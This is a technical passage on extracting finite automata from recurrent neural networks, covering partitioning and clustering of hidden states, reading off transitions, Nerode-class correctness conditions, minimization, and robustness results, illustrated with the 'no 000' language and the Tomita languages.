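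| Hierarchical clustering | distance, linkage rule, height of the cut | n(n − 1)/2 distances, each over N units |
| Self-organizing map with M nodes | M, links between nodes, how η and λ shrink | about n × M × N multiplications per round |

Wang and colleagues prefer clustering to a grid because it works better with many hidden units. The computation k-means needs grows only in proportion to the number of hidden units, N. The same is true of hierarchical clustering, but the number of vectors limits it because it compares every pair. A hundred strings averaging eight symbols give 800 vectors and about 320,000 distances, which are easy to compute. A million vectors would need 500 billion distances, while k-means with K = 20 on 100 units would take about two billion multiplications per round.

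Marzouk describes k-means as still the most popular clustering method for extraction because it is simple, even though one has to set the number of clusters, K, in advance. People usually choose a larger K than they expect to need and then minimize the automaton. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022), which uses k-means as a baseline, sets K to 20 for all the Tomita languages, and manual inspection suggested that the exact value mattered little. *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) increases K until the automaton first gives the same answers as the network on more than 99% of validation strings.

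The grid search tries every symbol from each cell, so it can discover states that no string in a sample would reach. K-means and self-organizing maps use only the recorded vectors, so they cannot find such states. They also ignore which vector followed which. Hierarchical clustering has the same limitations, except that in Alquézar and Sanfeliu's version the edges of the prefix tree can forbid a merge.

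### Nearby vectors that behave differently

*Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019) notes that clustering assumes nearby hidden states behave similarly. For extraction, two hidden states behave alike if the network gives the same answers from both after every possible continuation of the input. Distance is a proxy for this. As Jacobsson notes, the output layer may treat two nearby hidden states differently and two distant ones alike, and in a recurrent network the difference carries over to all later outputs.

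There is good evidence that clusters of hidden vectors often correspond to automaton states. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, trained 1350 networks on regular languages. They ran the same strings through each network and the smallest automaton for its language, which gave the true state for every hidden vector. They then clustered the vectors without these labels and measured how much each cluster mixed different states. In most of the cases they examined, clusters grouped vectors that belonged to the same state. This supports clustering for well-trained networks on languages with a known automaton, where extraction is least needed.

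The number of clusters can differ from the number of states, however. Muškardin and colleagues also built networks directly from automata, and the hidden vectors of these networks form one cluster for each transition. For the "no 000" language that means eight clusters, three of which represent state A because three transitions lead there. With K = 4, k-means would have to merge some of them. If each transition has its own hidden unit, all eight clusters are equally far apart, so the distances don't show which clusters belong to the same state.

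Marzouk relates the proxy to how much the network can stretch distances. Suppose that reading any symbol multiplies the distance between two hidden states by at most L. After t symbols, two states that started at distance d are at most L^t × d apart. If L is below 1, nearby states stay close, but all other states also draw together, and the network eventually loses all information except about its most recent input. A network that must keep track indefinitely of whether 000 has occurred therefore can't shrink all distances. A boundary separates the hidden states that encode an occurrence of 000 from those that don't, and two states near it can start very close together and end up far apart. Clustering works as long as the recorded vectors stay well away from such boundaries.

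The six values from the start of this section illustrate what happens when they do not. Suppose the unit is the entire network, and so also the response unit, and that each symbol changes its value from x to g(20x − 10), where g is the sigmoid. Values below 0.5 then fall toward 0, and values above 0.5 rise toward 1. The network rejects at 0.45 and accepts at 0.52, and two symbols later these values are about 0.01 and 0.88. This network has only two states, and the grid's cut at 0.5, which split the middle pair, separates them correctly. K-means with K = 3 puts 0.45 and 0.52 in one cluster, although the network always rejects from the first and accepts from the second, whatever symbols follow.

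## How are transitions, start state and accepting states read off?

A partition of the hidden-state space gives the automaton its states, one per cell. The automaton still needs a next cell for every cell and symbol, a start state, and an accept or reject label for each cell. Researchers choose these by different rules, so the same partition can give automata that accept different languages.

The two-unit network from the grid search, which classifies every string correctly for the "no 000" language, makes this easy to see. Suppose it reads all 16 strings of length four and we record its hidden state after every symbol, which gives 64 vectors. With K = 3, the k-means division with the lowest J is:

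| Cell | Strings that lead there | Vectors | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no 0 at the end | 31 | (1.000, 0.000) |
| 2 | one or two 0s at the end | 28 | (0.888, 0.499) |
| 3 | 000 has occurred | 5 | (0.084, 0.983) |

The language needs four states, so any automaton built on these three cells misclassifies at least one string. Which strings it misclassifies depends on how the transition from cell 2 on input 0 is read off.

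### Running one step from a single vector

The grid search runs the network one step from each cell's representative, the first hidden state to arrive there. Cell 2's representative is (0.953, 0.378), which the network reaches after reading the string 0. A second 0 takes it to (0.725, 0.804), which is also in cell 2, so the cell loops on 0. As a result, no transition leads to cell 3, and the automaton accepts every string.

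Zeng and colleagues instead ran the network from each cell's centre and directed the transition to the cell whose centre was nearest to the result. From (0.888, 0.499), a 0 leads to (0.541, 0.886), which is 0.47 from the centre of cell 3 and 0.52 from that of cell 2, so the transition goes to cell 3. The automaton now rejects every string with two 0s in a row, including 100.

The network never reaches the point (0.888, 0.499), which lies between the hidden states after one 0 and after two, and it may behave differently from there than from either state. If a cluster is tight, its centre is close to real hidden states and the two rules usually agree. In a wide cluster, one could instead step from the recorded vector nearest the centre, since some string does produce that hidden state.

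Moving a network's hidden state to a point it does not normally visit can change the network's answers considerably. Zeng and colleagues took a network that classified its whole training set correctly and rounded every hidden unit to 0 or 1 before feeding the state back, which lowered training accuracy to 85%. This rounding is equivalent to a grid with q = 2 whose representatives are the corners of the cube, so the drop may be due as much to badly placed cuts as to badly placed representatives.

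Like the grid search, the centre rule needs one network update per cell and symbol, and it also compares each result with all K centres. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of strings but grows with the size of the alphabet. With 20 cells and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the table has 200,000 entries.

Cell 2 has a transition conflict. When the network reads a 0 there, it stays in the cell if it has read one 0 before and leaves if it has read two. Neither automaton shows this conflict, because both rules compute each cell's transitions from only one vector.

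### Counting the moves the network makes

Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues (1998), in *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks*, read the transitions from a network's recorded hidden states. They took 106 sentences from a 1950s school reader, replaced each word with its category, such as noun or verb, and trained a first-order network with nine hidden units to predict the next category. They clustered the network's 642 hidden vectors with k-means and tabulated which cluster followed which on each input. When the same input led from one cluster to several others, they kept the most frequent destination.

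Wang and colleagues adopted this rule for the Tomita languages, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, used it again to compare several types of network. For the 16 strings above, the counts are:

| From | On 0 | On 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 20 to cell 2 | 20 to cell 1 |
| Cell 2 | 8 to cell 2, 3 to cell 3 | 11 to cell 1 |
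| Cell 3 | 1 to cell 3 | 1 to cell 3 |

Five of the six entries have a single destination. The entry for cell 2 on 0 has two, so the conflict is visible in the counts. The rule keeps the 8 moves that stay in cell 2 and discards the 3 that go to cell 3. Cell 2 therefore loops on 0, and the automaton accepts every string, as it did with the representative. Counting more strings cannot put the moves to cell 3 in the majority, because the network has to read a second 0 before it can read a third, so moves that stay in cell 2 are always at least as common.

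The discarded moves are worth recording even if the automaton doesn't use them. A split of 8 to 3 suggests that the cell mixes different states, while a split of 500 to 1 may come from a single stray vector. Some conflicts are harmless, since the two destinations may be duplicates of one state.

One can also keep all the destinations, though the result is then no longer a DFA. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) turns the counts into probabilities, which here would send cell 2 to itself with probability 8/11 and to cell 3 with probability 3/11. After 000, such an automaton is in cell 2 with probability 0.53 and in cell 3 with probability 0.47. The wrong answer is slightly more likely, but the probabilities preserve the uncertainty that a majority vote discards.

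Another option is a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several transitions from one state on the same symbol and accepts a string if any path ends in an accepting state. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022), merged states inherit all the transitions of the originals, so a merged state can have several transitions on the same symbol. Every nondeterministic automaton has an equivalent DFA, but here that DFA would accept every string, because one path can always stay in cell 2 until the next 1.

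Counting transitions takes one network update for every symbol of every string. The binary strings of up to 15 symbols contain 917,506 symbols in total, but computing each shared prefix only once reduces the number of updates to 65,534. A clustering method has to collect these hidden states anyway, so counting adds only one pass through the recorded states. A larger alphabet adds computation only because it takes more strings to show every transition.

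According to Wang and colleagues, breadth-first search gives a relatively consistent transition table but takes a lot of computation when the alphabet is large, while sampling takes less computation but can give inconsistent transitions. Breadth-first search is more consistent partly because it doesn't check for conflicts. Marzouk notes that only sampling can encounter them.

Some researchers who looked for conflicts found none. *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks* reports none in any of its experiments and attributes this to the continuity of the network's update, which takes nearby vectors to nearby vectors, but continuity doesn't prevent conflicts near a boundary. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), the networks trained with noise in their hidden units, and each symbol took every cluster to a single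 cluster. Noise during training plausibly pushes the groups of hidden states apart, because a network whose groups lie close together will misclassify strings when the noise moves a vector from one group to another. Both findings cover only the strings the researchers ran.

### The start state

The simplest rule picks the cell containing the network's hidden state before any input as the start state. In the example, this is cell 1, which contains the initial vector (1, 0). Merrill and Tsilivis do the same in their k-means baseline, except that their network reads a marker at the beginning of every string, so their start state is the cluster containing the hidden state after the marker.

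The experimenter usually chooses the initial vector, which may be far from every hidden state the network produces later. Its nearest centre can then belong to a cluster that behaves differently. *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks* avoids this by leaving the initial vector out of the clusters and giving it a state of its own. *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN* (2018) also adds a separate start state, which contains no recorded vectors. A separate start state adds at most one state to the automaton, and minimization removes it if it duplicates another.

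Schellhammer and colleagues never reset the hidden state between sentences, so they had no initial vector for each sentence. Their automaton returns to its start state when it reads the sentence-boundary marker.

### Accepting and rejecting cells

Each cell needs one label, but the network can accept at some hidden states in a cell and reject at others. The grid search applies the 0.5 threshold to the response unit of the cell's representative, and *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN* labels a cluster by its centre. Merrill and Tsilivis label every recorded vector in the cluster and take a majority vote. In *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, a cell is accepting if at least one accepted string ends in it.

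These rules agree when all the vectors in a cell have the same label. But suppose a cell held the 8 vectors after two 0s, which the network accepts, and the 5 vectors after 000, which it rejects. The first vector to arrive is accepting, and so is the majority, but the response unit of the centre is 0.479 because the rejected vectors have values near 0. The cell is then accepting by the vote and rejecting by its centre. A vote also depends on how often each vector occurs in the record. If one accepted string is enough to make a cell accepting, a single error by the network can mislabel the cell.

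Merrill and Tsilivis's baseline chose both transitions and state labels by majority vote, and it found the correct automaton for Tomita languages 1 to 6. On language 7, its accuracy was only 57%, and its smallest automaton had a single state, which gives every string the same answer. Merrill and Tsilivis don't say which step failed.

Some researchers, including Giles and colleagues, add an end symbol to the alphabet. Wang and colleagues ended each string with a 2, while Zeng and colleagues used no end symbol. With an end symbol, the network gives its answer after reading that symbol, and training does not directly constrain the response unit before then. To label a cell, one feeds the network the end symbol starting from that cell and checks whether it accepts. If each cell has a representative or a centre, this takes one more update per cell. If one counts transitions instead, one treats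 the end symbol as another letter and looks at the labels of the cells it leads to.

### Transitions that no string has shown

Stepping the network from a vector fills every entry in the transition table, but counting transitions leaves an entry empty if no recorded string uses it. With a larger alphabet, most entries can be empty. The 22-state automaton that Schellhammer and colleagues extracted had 68 of 220 possible transitions.

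Merrill and Tsilivis define their automata with an extra "undefined" state, which rejects and has no way out. Every missing transition leads there, so they count three states for the "no 000" language instead of four, leaving out the dead state D. Sending missing transitions to a rejecting state works when strings are missing because they are not in the language, but not when they are missing because the sample was small. The automaton read off the single string 10010 in the first section lacks a transition from C on 0, which should lead to a rejecting state, and one from B on 1, which should lead back to A. A rejecting sink gets the first right, but it also makes the automaton reject 01 and 101, which are in the language.

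Running more strings can also fill in missing transitions. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* generates additional strings from the training set to observe more transitions, but still needs a separate rule for the entries that remain empty. Another way to fill an entry is to take a recorded vector from the cell and run the network one step on the missing symbol.

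A partial automaton reflects the data more faithfully but gives no answer on some strings. Schellhammer and colleagues wanted a prediction at every word, so they sent missing transitions to a "rescue" state and predicted a noun, the most common category. By default, the rescue state was the one whose inputs came earliest in the sentence on average.

Schellhammer and colleagues tested their automata on the same text that had supplied the transitions, yet the automata had no transition for 0.5% to 4.2% of the words. The majority rule is probably the cause. When the automaton follows a majority move where the network made a minority one, the two end up in different cells, and the next word may have no recorded transition from the automaton's cell. Removing the rare transitions from the ten-state automaton left 23 of its 45. Missing transitions rose from 1.7% to 10.3% of the words, but the share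 of correct predictions fell by only one or two points from 53%. With each of the other nine states as the rescue state, the pruned automaton scored between 49% and 54%, so the choice of rescue state affected accuracy about as much as removing half of the transitions.

### Which strings to run

A natural first choice is to run the network on all short strings. In an automaton with k states, each reachable state is at most k − 1 symbols from the start state, so the strings of up to k symbols cover every transition. For ten states and two symbols, that is 2047 strings. But here k is the number of cells before minimization, and 20 cells could require all strings of up to 20 symbols, about two million.

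A random sample can include longer strings, but it may visit the states very unevenly. In the "no 000" language, a random string reaches the dead state D after 14 symbols on average. Suppose a coarse partition puts B and D in one cell. On a 1, the network goes from B to A, but from D it stays in D. In the 16 strings of length four, 8 of the 9 moves from this cell on 1 go to A. In a random string of length 100, about 2 such moves go to A and 43 stay in D. The majority rule would therefore extract different transitions from the same network and cells, depending only on string length.

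Researchers partly correct for this by balancing the sample. Merrill and Tsilivis extract from strings of length 10, each equally likely to be a member of the language or a random string. According to Marzouk, researchers usually generate training data by drawing strings uniformly up to a maximum length of at least twice the number of states in the smallest automaton. They use this length because two different minimal automata with k states always disagree on some string of fewer than 2k symbols. But a sample from that range may not include such a string, and the rule requires knowing k in advance.

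Marzouk also proposes building training strings by finding several prefixes that lead to each state of the target automaton and appending random continuations to them. Rare states would then get as much data as common ones, which would also help extraction. Because the scheme requires the target automaton, it is useful for testing a method but not for discovering an unknown language.

The network is most reliable on its training strings and others like them. On much longer strings, the groups of hidden states can blur together, as Zeng and colleagues observed, and the additional vectors then introduce conflicts. But the limits of the training data also affect the automaton. Wang and colleagues used only strings of 3 to 15 symbols, and their automata had 6 states instead of the correct 5 for language 3, 5 instead of 4 for language 4, and 7 instead of 5 for language 7. They attribute the extra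 states to the automata also having to enforce the minimum length. This can only be part of the explanation for language 4, because an automaton that accepts exactly the strings of three or more symbols without 000 needs ten states. Five are enough to reject the empty string and classify all other strings correctly.

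## When is the extracted automaton correct, and what can minimization repair?

An automaton exactly reproduces a network if the two give the same answer on every string, however long. Whether an extracted automaton does this depends mainly on which hidden states share a cell and how the network would respond to further input from each of them. The three-cell partition of the two-unit network put the hidden states after one 0 and after two 0s in the same cell, so no rule for reading off transitions could give a correct automaton. Other partitions caused no errors even though they put thousands of hidden states in one cell.

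### Nerode classes

The vector h_w is the network's hidden state after it has read the string w. For the empty string, this is the initial vector. The reachable hidden states are the vectors h_w for all strings w. Two of them are equivalent if the network gives the same answer from both after every continuation of the input, including the empty one. A Nerode class, named after the mathematician Anil Nerode, is the set of all reachable hidden states equivalent to a given one.

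The two-unit network classifies every string correctly for the "no 000" language, so it has four Nerode classes, which match the states A to D. The initial vector (1, 0) and the hidden state after 001, (0.998, 0.002), are in the same class. The hidden states after 0 and after 00 are in different classes, because reading one more 0 gives 00 in the first case, which is in the language, and 000 in the second, which is not.

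If hidden states h and h′ are equivalent, they remain equivalent after the network reads any symbol k. Otherwise, some continuation z would lead to different answers from F_k(h) and F_k(h′), so k followed by z would lead to different answers from h and h′, which contradicts their equivalence.

Tiňo, Horne and colleagues (1995), in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied this idea to networks that exactly reproduce a finite machine without duplicate states. Treating each class of network states as a single state gives the same machine with its states renamed. A correct extraction therefore only has to avoid mixing classes, and doesn't need to find the network's "real" clusters.

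### A sufficient condition

Suppose an extraction method satisfies two conditions:

1. Each cell lies inside one Nerode class, so all the reachable hidden states in it are equivalent.
2. The start state is the cell of the initial vector, and the method reads each transition and each accept or reject label from a reachable hidden state in the cell concerned.

The automaton then accepts exactly the strings that the network accepts.

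We prove by induction on string length that after reading any string w, the automaton is in a cell whose hidden states are equivalent to h_w. This holds for the empty string because the start state is the cell containing the initial vector.

Now suppose the claim is true of w, the automaton is in cell c after reading w, and the next symbol is k. The method filled in this transition by taking a reachable hidden state h in c and finding the cell that contains F_k(h). Since h is equivalent to h_w, F_k(h) is equivalent to F_k(h_w), the network's hidden state after w followed by k. By the first condition, the other hidden states in the new cell are also equivalent to F_k(h_w), so the claim is true of the longer string.

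The label of the automaton's current cell is the network's answer at some hidden state in that cell. The network gives the same answer at h_w, because the definition of equivalence includes the empty continuation. The automaton and the network therefore agree on w.

The proof allows transition conflicts. If two hidden states in one cell move to different cells on the same symbol, both destinations lie inside the same class, so either is correct. Choosing between them by first arrival, majority vote or coin toss would give a correct automaton, though the duplicate states may differ. The automaton may also be in a different cell from the network's hidden state, as long as both cells belong to the same class.

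Blair and Pollack proved a related result for partitions without conflicts. If no cell mixes accepted and rejected hidden states, and each symbol takes all the hidden states in a cell to a single cell, the automaton models the network exactly. Two hidden states in the same cell then reach the same cell after any further input, so they always get the same answer, and every cell lies inside one class.

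The grid search can be exact under a weaker condition than the first. It computes only one vector per cell and symbol, and its automaton is exact if and only if each of these vectors is equivalent to the representative of the cell it lands in. The same induction proves that this condition is sufficient. It is also necessary. Suppose the search reaches a cell first by the string v and later by the string w, and h_v and h_w are not equivalent. Then some continuation z separates them, but the automaton is in the same state after v and w, so it misclassifies either vz or wz. Hidden states that the search never computes, such as those produced by very long strings, need not be equivalent to the representative of their cell.

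Testing cannot confirm equivalence, because there are infinitely many continuations to try, but the distances between hidden states can sometimes guarantee a correct automaton. If hidden states of different classes are always at least a distance d apart, any partition whose cells are less than d across keeps the classes separate. In the two-unit network, the closest hidden states of different classes, one from A and one from B, are about 0.38 apart. The diagonal of a grid cell is √2/q, which is about 0.35 at q = 4, so every q of 4 or more must give a correct automaton. At q = 3 the diagonal is 0.47, so success is not guaranteed, and the search succeeded only narrowly. At q = 2 it failed.

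### Where the guarantee lapses

Reading transitions from cluster centres breaks the second condition, because usually no string leads to a centre. The proof then fails even if all recorded vectors in the cluster are equivalent.

The second-order network is partly protected against errors from this source. On a given symbol, each unit's input is a weighted sum of the hidden values, so the input from the centre is the average of the inputs from the cluster's vectors. Because the sigmoid is increasing, the centre gives each unit a new value between the smallest and largest that those vectors give it. If a symbol takes the whole cluster to one small region, it takes the centre there too. But if it takes different parts of the cluster to two duplicates of a state in opposite corners of the cube, the centre may land between them, in a cell that belongs to another state.

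Unseen transitions are a separate problem because the extracted automaton uses a default in their place, such as a move to a rejecting sink. The induction then works only for strings that never use the default.

A small record of hidden states can be enough to extract a correct automaton if it covers every transition. The five strings 1, 01, 001, 0000 and 0001 use all eight transitions of the "no 000" automaton and produce only nine different hidden states. If each cell holds exactly the recorded vectors of one automaton state, counting transitions gives an automaton that is correct on strings of every length. Only the recorded vectors in each cell need to be equivalent, because the method uses no others.

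The guarantee also assumes that the network has finitely many Nerode classes. Marzouk states the Myhill–Nerode theorem for strings. Two strings are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both always puts both in the language or both outside it, and a language is regular if and only if it has finitely many classes of equivalent strings. For the language that a network accepts, the theorem also applies to hidden states, because strings w and v are equivalent exactly when their hidden states h_w and h_v are equivalent.

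If the network's own language is not regular, it has infinitely many classes, so any finite partition must put hidden states from different classes in the same cell. No finite automaton matches such a network on all strings. A finer partition may postpone the errors to longer strings, but it can't remove them all.

### Splitting is harmless, merging is not

The earlier three-cell partition for the "no 000" language has one cell for A, one for D and a merged cell for B and C. Both the first-arrived rule and the majority rule make the merged cell loop on 0, so the automaton accepts every string. The centre rule instead sends the merged cell to D on 0, so the automaton rejects every string containing 00. The error counts below are for the 2047 strings of up to ten symbols.

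| Merged cell on 0 | Strings accepted | Strings misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| stays in the merged cell | all 2047 | 944, all those containing 000 |
| moves to D | the 375 without 00 | 728, those containing 00 but not 000 |

No third choice avoids both kinds of error, because any automaton built on these cells gives the same answer to 00 and 000.

Which of the two automata looks better depends on the test strings. Random strings of 100 symbols almost always contain 000, so on them the automaton that accepts everything is wrong more than 99.9% of the time. The automaton that rejects every string containing 00 is wrong on only about 0.03% of them, although it misclassifies more than a third of the short strings.

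Splitting a class between cells has no such effect. Suppose the partition has two cells for A, and on reading a 1, some hidden states in B move to one and some to the other. This is also a transition conflict, but both destinations accept, and the same continuations lead from both to rejection. The only drawbacks are a larger automaton and more table entries to fill. With 20 cells and two symbols, the recorded strings must cover 40 transitions instead of eight.

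This is why people choose more clusters than they expect to need, and why Wang and colleagues warn against setting K too small.

### Minimization, round by round

Minimization removes the duplicates. The simplest method, Edward Moore's, starts by assuming that states are the same unless they differ in their labels, and then looks for reasons to separate them. The following six-state automaton for the "no 000" language has two copies of the start state and two of the dead state:

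| State | On 0 | On 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (start) | B | A2 | yes |
| A2 | B | A2 | yes |
| B | C | A1 | yes |
| C | D1 | A2 | yes |
| D1 | D2 | D2 | no |
| D2 | D2 | D1 | no |

The algorithm first divides the states into two blocks, accepting and rejecting. In each round, it keeps two states in the same block together only if they lead to the same block on 0 and to the same block on 1.

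| Round | Blocks | Reason for the split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {A1, A2, B, C}, {D1, D2} | accept or reject |
| 1 | {A1, A2, B}, {C}, {D1, D2} | on 0, C leads to a rejecting state |
| 2 | {A1, A2}, {B}, {C}, {D1, D2} | on 0, B leads to C |
| 3 | no change | |

The procedure ends when a round splits no block. Each block then becomes one state, which gives the four-state automaton with states A to D. After round r, two states are in the same block exactly if no continuation of r or fewer symbols separates them. For example, the continuation 0 separates C from A1, A2 and B, and 00 separates B from A1 and A2. Every round would give the same blocks if B led to A2 on 1 instead of to A1, so it doesn't matter how the method settled that conflict.

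With n states and m symbols, a round takes n × m lookups. Every round except the last adds at least one block, so there are fewer than n rounds and at most about m × n² lookups in total. John Hopcroft published a faster algorithm in 1971 that takes time proportional to n log n for a fixed alphabet. It uses one block at a time to split the others according to which states lead into it. After a split, it often has to process only the smaller part. For an automaton of 60,000 states, n² is 3.6 billion, while n log₂ n is about 950,000. Moore's algorithm usually needs far fewer than n rounds, so the difference is usually smaller in practice.

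Zeng and colleagues also obtained a six-state automaton for this language and reduced it to four states with Moore's algorithm. They extracted it from their network with two-valued feedback, where only finitely many hidden vectors can occur and each becomes a state. Because each cell contains a single vector, it can't mix classes, so the extracted automaton is an exact copy of the network even before minimization.

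Minimization never changes which strings an automaton accepts, so it can't correct one that accepts the wrong strings. In the automaton that loops on 0, it first removes D, which no string reaches. The two remaining states both accept, and no string distinguishes them, so it merges them into one accepting state with a loop on each symbol. It leaves the automaton that moves to D on 0 unchanged, because its three states already form the smallest DFA for "no 00". Both results look as tidy as a correct extraction. The transition table no longer shows that the merged cell held two kinds of hidden state, so recovering the distinction requires going back to the network.

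Omlin and Giles suggest that differences due to q or to the order of the symbols are generally not significant, because minimization reduces many of the automata to the same one. This holds if the automata differ only in their duplicate states, but not if some of them merge classes. In their experiments, one network gave different minimized automata at different values of q.

Merging classes can make an extracted automaton more accurate on the target language, even though it then agrees less with the network. If the network misclassifies some long strings, it has classes that the language lacks, and an exact extraction would copy its mistakes. Merging a surplus class with the right neighbour removes those mistakes.

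### Does the network have finitely many classes?

Moore's minimization algorithm also works on hidden states. Blair and Pollack divide the reachable hidden states into those where the network accepts and those where it rejects. They then repeatedly split each part according to which parts its members move to on 0 and on 1. If a round splits nothing, the parts correspond to the Nerode classes and are the states of the smallest automaton for the network's language. If the language is not regular, the splitting never ends.

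A computer can't store infinitely many hidden states, so Blair and Pollack rounded each one to the nearest point on an evenly spaced lattice. Splitting must then eventually stop for any network. To detect non-regular languages, they compared the automata extracted at two lattice resolutions. An automaton that stays the same size on the finer lattice suggests a regular language, while rapid growth suggests a non-regular one. They stress that this is strong evidence but not proof.

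They trained networks with two hidden units on Tomita's own short lists of strings, leaving out the empty string. The table gives the number of states in the largest automaton for each network once it had learned its list:

| Language | 200 × 200 lattice | 500 × 500 lattice | Smallest DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4 | 2052 | 7248 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
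| 6 | 7123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

Five of the seven networks had apparently learned non-regular languages that fit the examples. With more training, the networks for languages 4 and 6 learned regular languages, and their automata shrank to the smallest size possible at both resolutions. The networks for languages 2, 3 and 7 still recognized non-regular languages after 10,000 passes through the training strings.

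After 371 training passes, the "no 000" network classified its training strings correctly, but the analysis gave an automaton of up to 2564 states. One more pass changed the weights by only 0.004 in total, and three rounds of splitting then gave the correct four-state DFA. A small training error therefore doesn't show that a network has finitely many classes, and neither do weights close to those of a network that does.

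The network for language 5 seems to recognize a regular language, but its hidden states look scattered, without clear clusters. The fine lattice still gave an automaton with seven states. The target's minimal automaton has four, and the procedure leaves no duplicate states, so the network learned a regular language other than the target. This example also shows that a network can have a small number of classes that are hard to find by clustering.

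Blair and Pollack don't claim that the test is efficient in higher dimensions. A lattice with 500 points per hidden unit has 250,000 points for two units and about 4 × 10²¹ for eight.

### What robust recognition guarantees

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a network that robustly recognizes a regular language must have a separate region of its state space for each state of the language's smallest DFA. As restated in *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a text on discrete-time recurrent networks, the theorem requires these regions to be disjoint and closed and to have non-empty interiors. A closed region includes its boundary, and one with a non-empty interior contains at least a small ball, so it can't be a single point or a curve. From any point in a region, the network gives the same answers as the DFA does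 from the corresponding state.

"Robustly" means in the presence of noise. In Casey's setting, as Tiňo and colleagues explain it, each hidden state may differ from the value the network should have computed by at most some small number ε. The network must classify every string correctly, whatever its length, for every sequence of such errors. The accept and reject regions must also be closed. Casey argues that any network on a digital computer makes rounding errors, so only solutions that tolerate them are of interest.

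If a network stays correct when noise moves each hidden state, including the initial one, by any distance less than ε, then strings that lead to different states of the smallest DFA must have hidden states at least 2ε apart. Let w and v be two such strings, with hidden states h_w and h_v, and let z be a continuation that separates them. If h_w and h_v were less than 2ε apart, noise could move both to the point halfway between them. The network would then give both strings the same answer after z, which would be wrong for one of them.

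The unit cube has room for only finitely many points at least 2ε apart, so the network has finitely many classes and its language is regular. With two hidden units and ε = 0.1, there can be at most 45 classes. Dividing the range of each of the N hidden units into q intervals gives grid cells with diagonal √N/q, so any q above √N/(2ε) is guaranteed to keep different classes in separate cells. For eight units and ε = 0.1, q = 15 is enough.

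Casey drew both conclusions, but the original proof that noisy networks can recognize only regular languages contained a technical error. *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) repaired the proof and restated the underlying theorem in a more general form.

The limit on the size of the errors is essential. Maass and Sontag showed in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* that recurrent networks cannot recognize many regular languages if the noise can reach a sufficiently large part of the state space, as Gaussian noise can. The "no 000" language should be one of them, because the hidden state has to keep a record that 000 has occurred, however many symbols follow, and noise that can move the state anywhere will eventually erase that record.

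A network can also be correct on every string without being robust. Tiňo and colleagues point out that each Nerode class is the intersection of infinitely many conditions, one for every continuation. The hidden states that satisfy any single condition form an open set, so each has some room around it, but an infinite intersection of open sets need not be open. If a class is not open, some of its states have non-equivalent states arbitrarily close to them, and an arbitrarily small error can change a later answer. In experiments on small machines, they tested a dense lattice of points with a finite set of strings and found regions that were mostly connected and simple in shape, which favours both grids and clustering. These networks had only two or three recurrent hidden units.

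Ordinary training doesn't ensure robustness. In some of Zeng and colleagues' networks, groups of hidden states merged on long strings, so those networks did not meet Casey's condition. Adding noise during training appears to help. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* reports that a small amount of noise in the activation function pushes the hidden units toward their extreme values, where further noise has little effect.

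In 1994, before Casey's theorem, Kolen objected in *Fool's Gold* that nearby hidden states can diverge exponentially until they spread over the whole range of states the network visits. Hidden states from one cell will then end up in different cells after the same input, however small the cells are, and the extracted automaton will look nondeterministic. In his example, a three-unit network without inputs, 1000 points that started within a ball of radius 0.01 lay on both sides of the output boundary after seven steps.

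Casey's theorem resolves Kolen's objection for robust networks. Their hidden states may still diverge, but only within a region, where divergence never changes an answer. The theorem does not cover other networks. Wang and colleagues report addressing Kolen's concern by training networks from random initial hidden vectors and finding that extraction was insensitive to the choice of vector. This is only indirect evidence, because they varied the starting point between networks, while Kolen's argument concerns neighbouring hidden states within a single network. It does suggest that networks trained on the Tomita languages seldom behave like Kolen's example.

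## How do the number and placement of cells change the automaton's size and accuracy?

If a network has learned its language exactly, the finest practical partition is a good choice, because splitting a Nerode class between cells does not make the automaton less accurate, while merging two classes can. Most trained networks, however, misclassify a few strings, usually long ones. A fine partition reproduces these mistakes in the automaton, while a coarse one sometimes leaves them out. The best number of cells therefore depends on whether the automaton should describe the network or the language that the training strings were drawn from.

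The two-unit network for the "no 000" language makes no mistakes, so for this network only the merging of classes matters. At q = 2 the grid search merges classes and gives an automaton that accepts every string, but at every higher q the minimized automaton is correct and has four states.

### Raising the quantization level

Giles and colleagues trained four networks to infer an unknown ten-state language from examples, two with 6 hidden units and two with 10. One of the 6-unit networks never learned the training set. The other gave the correct ten-state DFA at q = 2, 3 and 4, and one of the 10-unit networks gave it at q = 2. At the other values of q, no two minimized automata were alike, and most had more than 100 states.

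These large automata had already been minimized, so merging any two of their states would change the answer for some string. They may still describe the networks better than the ten-state DFA. That DFA makes no errors, so it cannot match the networks exactly, because they misclassified some strings of up to 15 symbols. But each network's language has only one smallest DFA, so at most one of the different automata extracted from a given network can match it exactly. Giles and colleagues did not report how often the large automata agreed with the networks, so it is unclear how many of the extra states come from the networks' mistakes and how many from badly placed cuts.

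The same researchers trained a four-unit network on the "no 000" language for about 70 passes over its training strings, extracting automata at several values of q as it learned. The number of states started small, rose, and then fell as the network learned the language. It probably started small because the small initial weights keep all hidden states near the middle of the cube, and therefore in few cells. Once the network had learned the language, larger values of q still gave more states before minimization, but after minimization every q gave the same four-state automaton. Since different values of q divide the cube in different places, this agreement suggests that the classes lie well apart.

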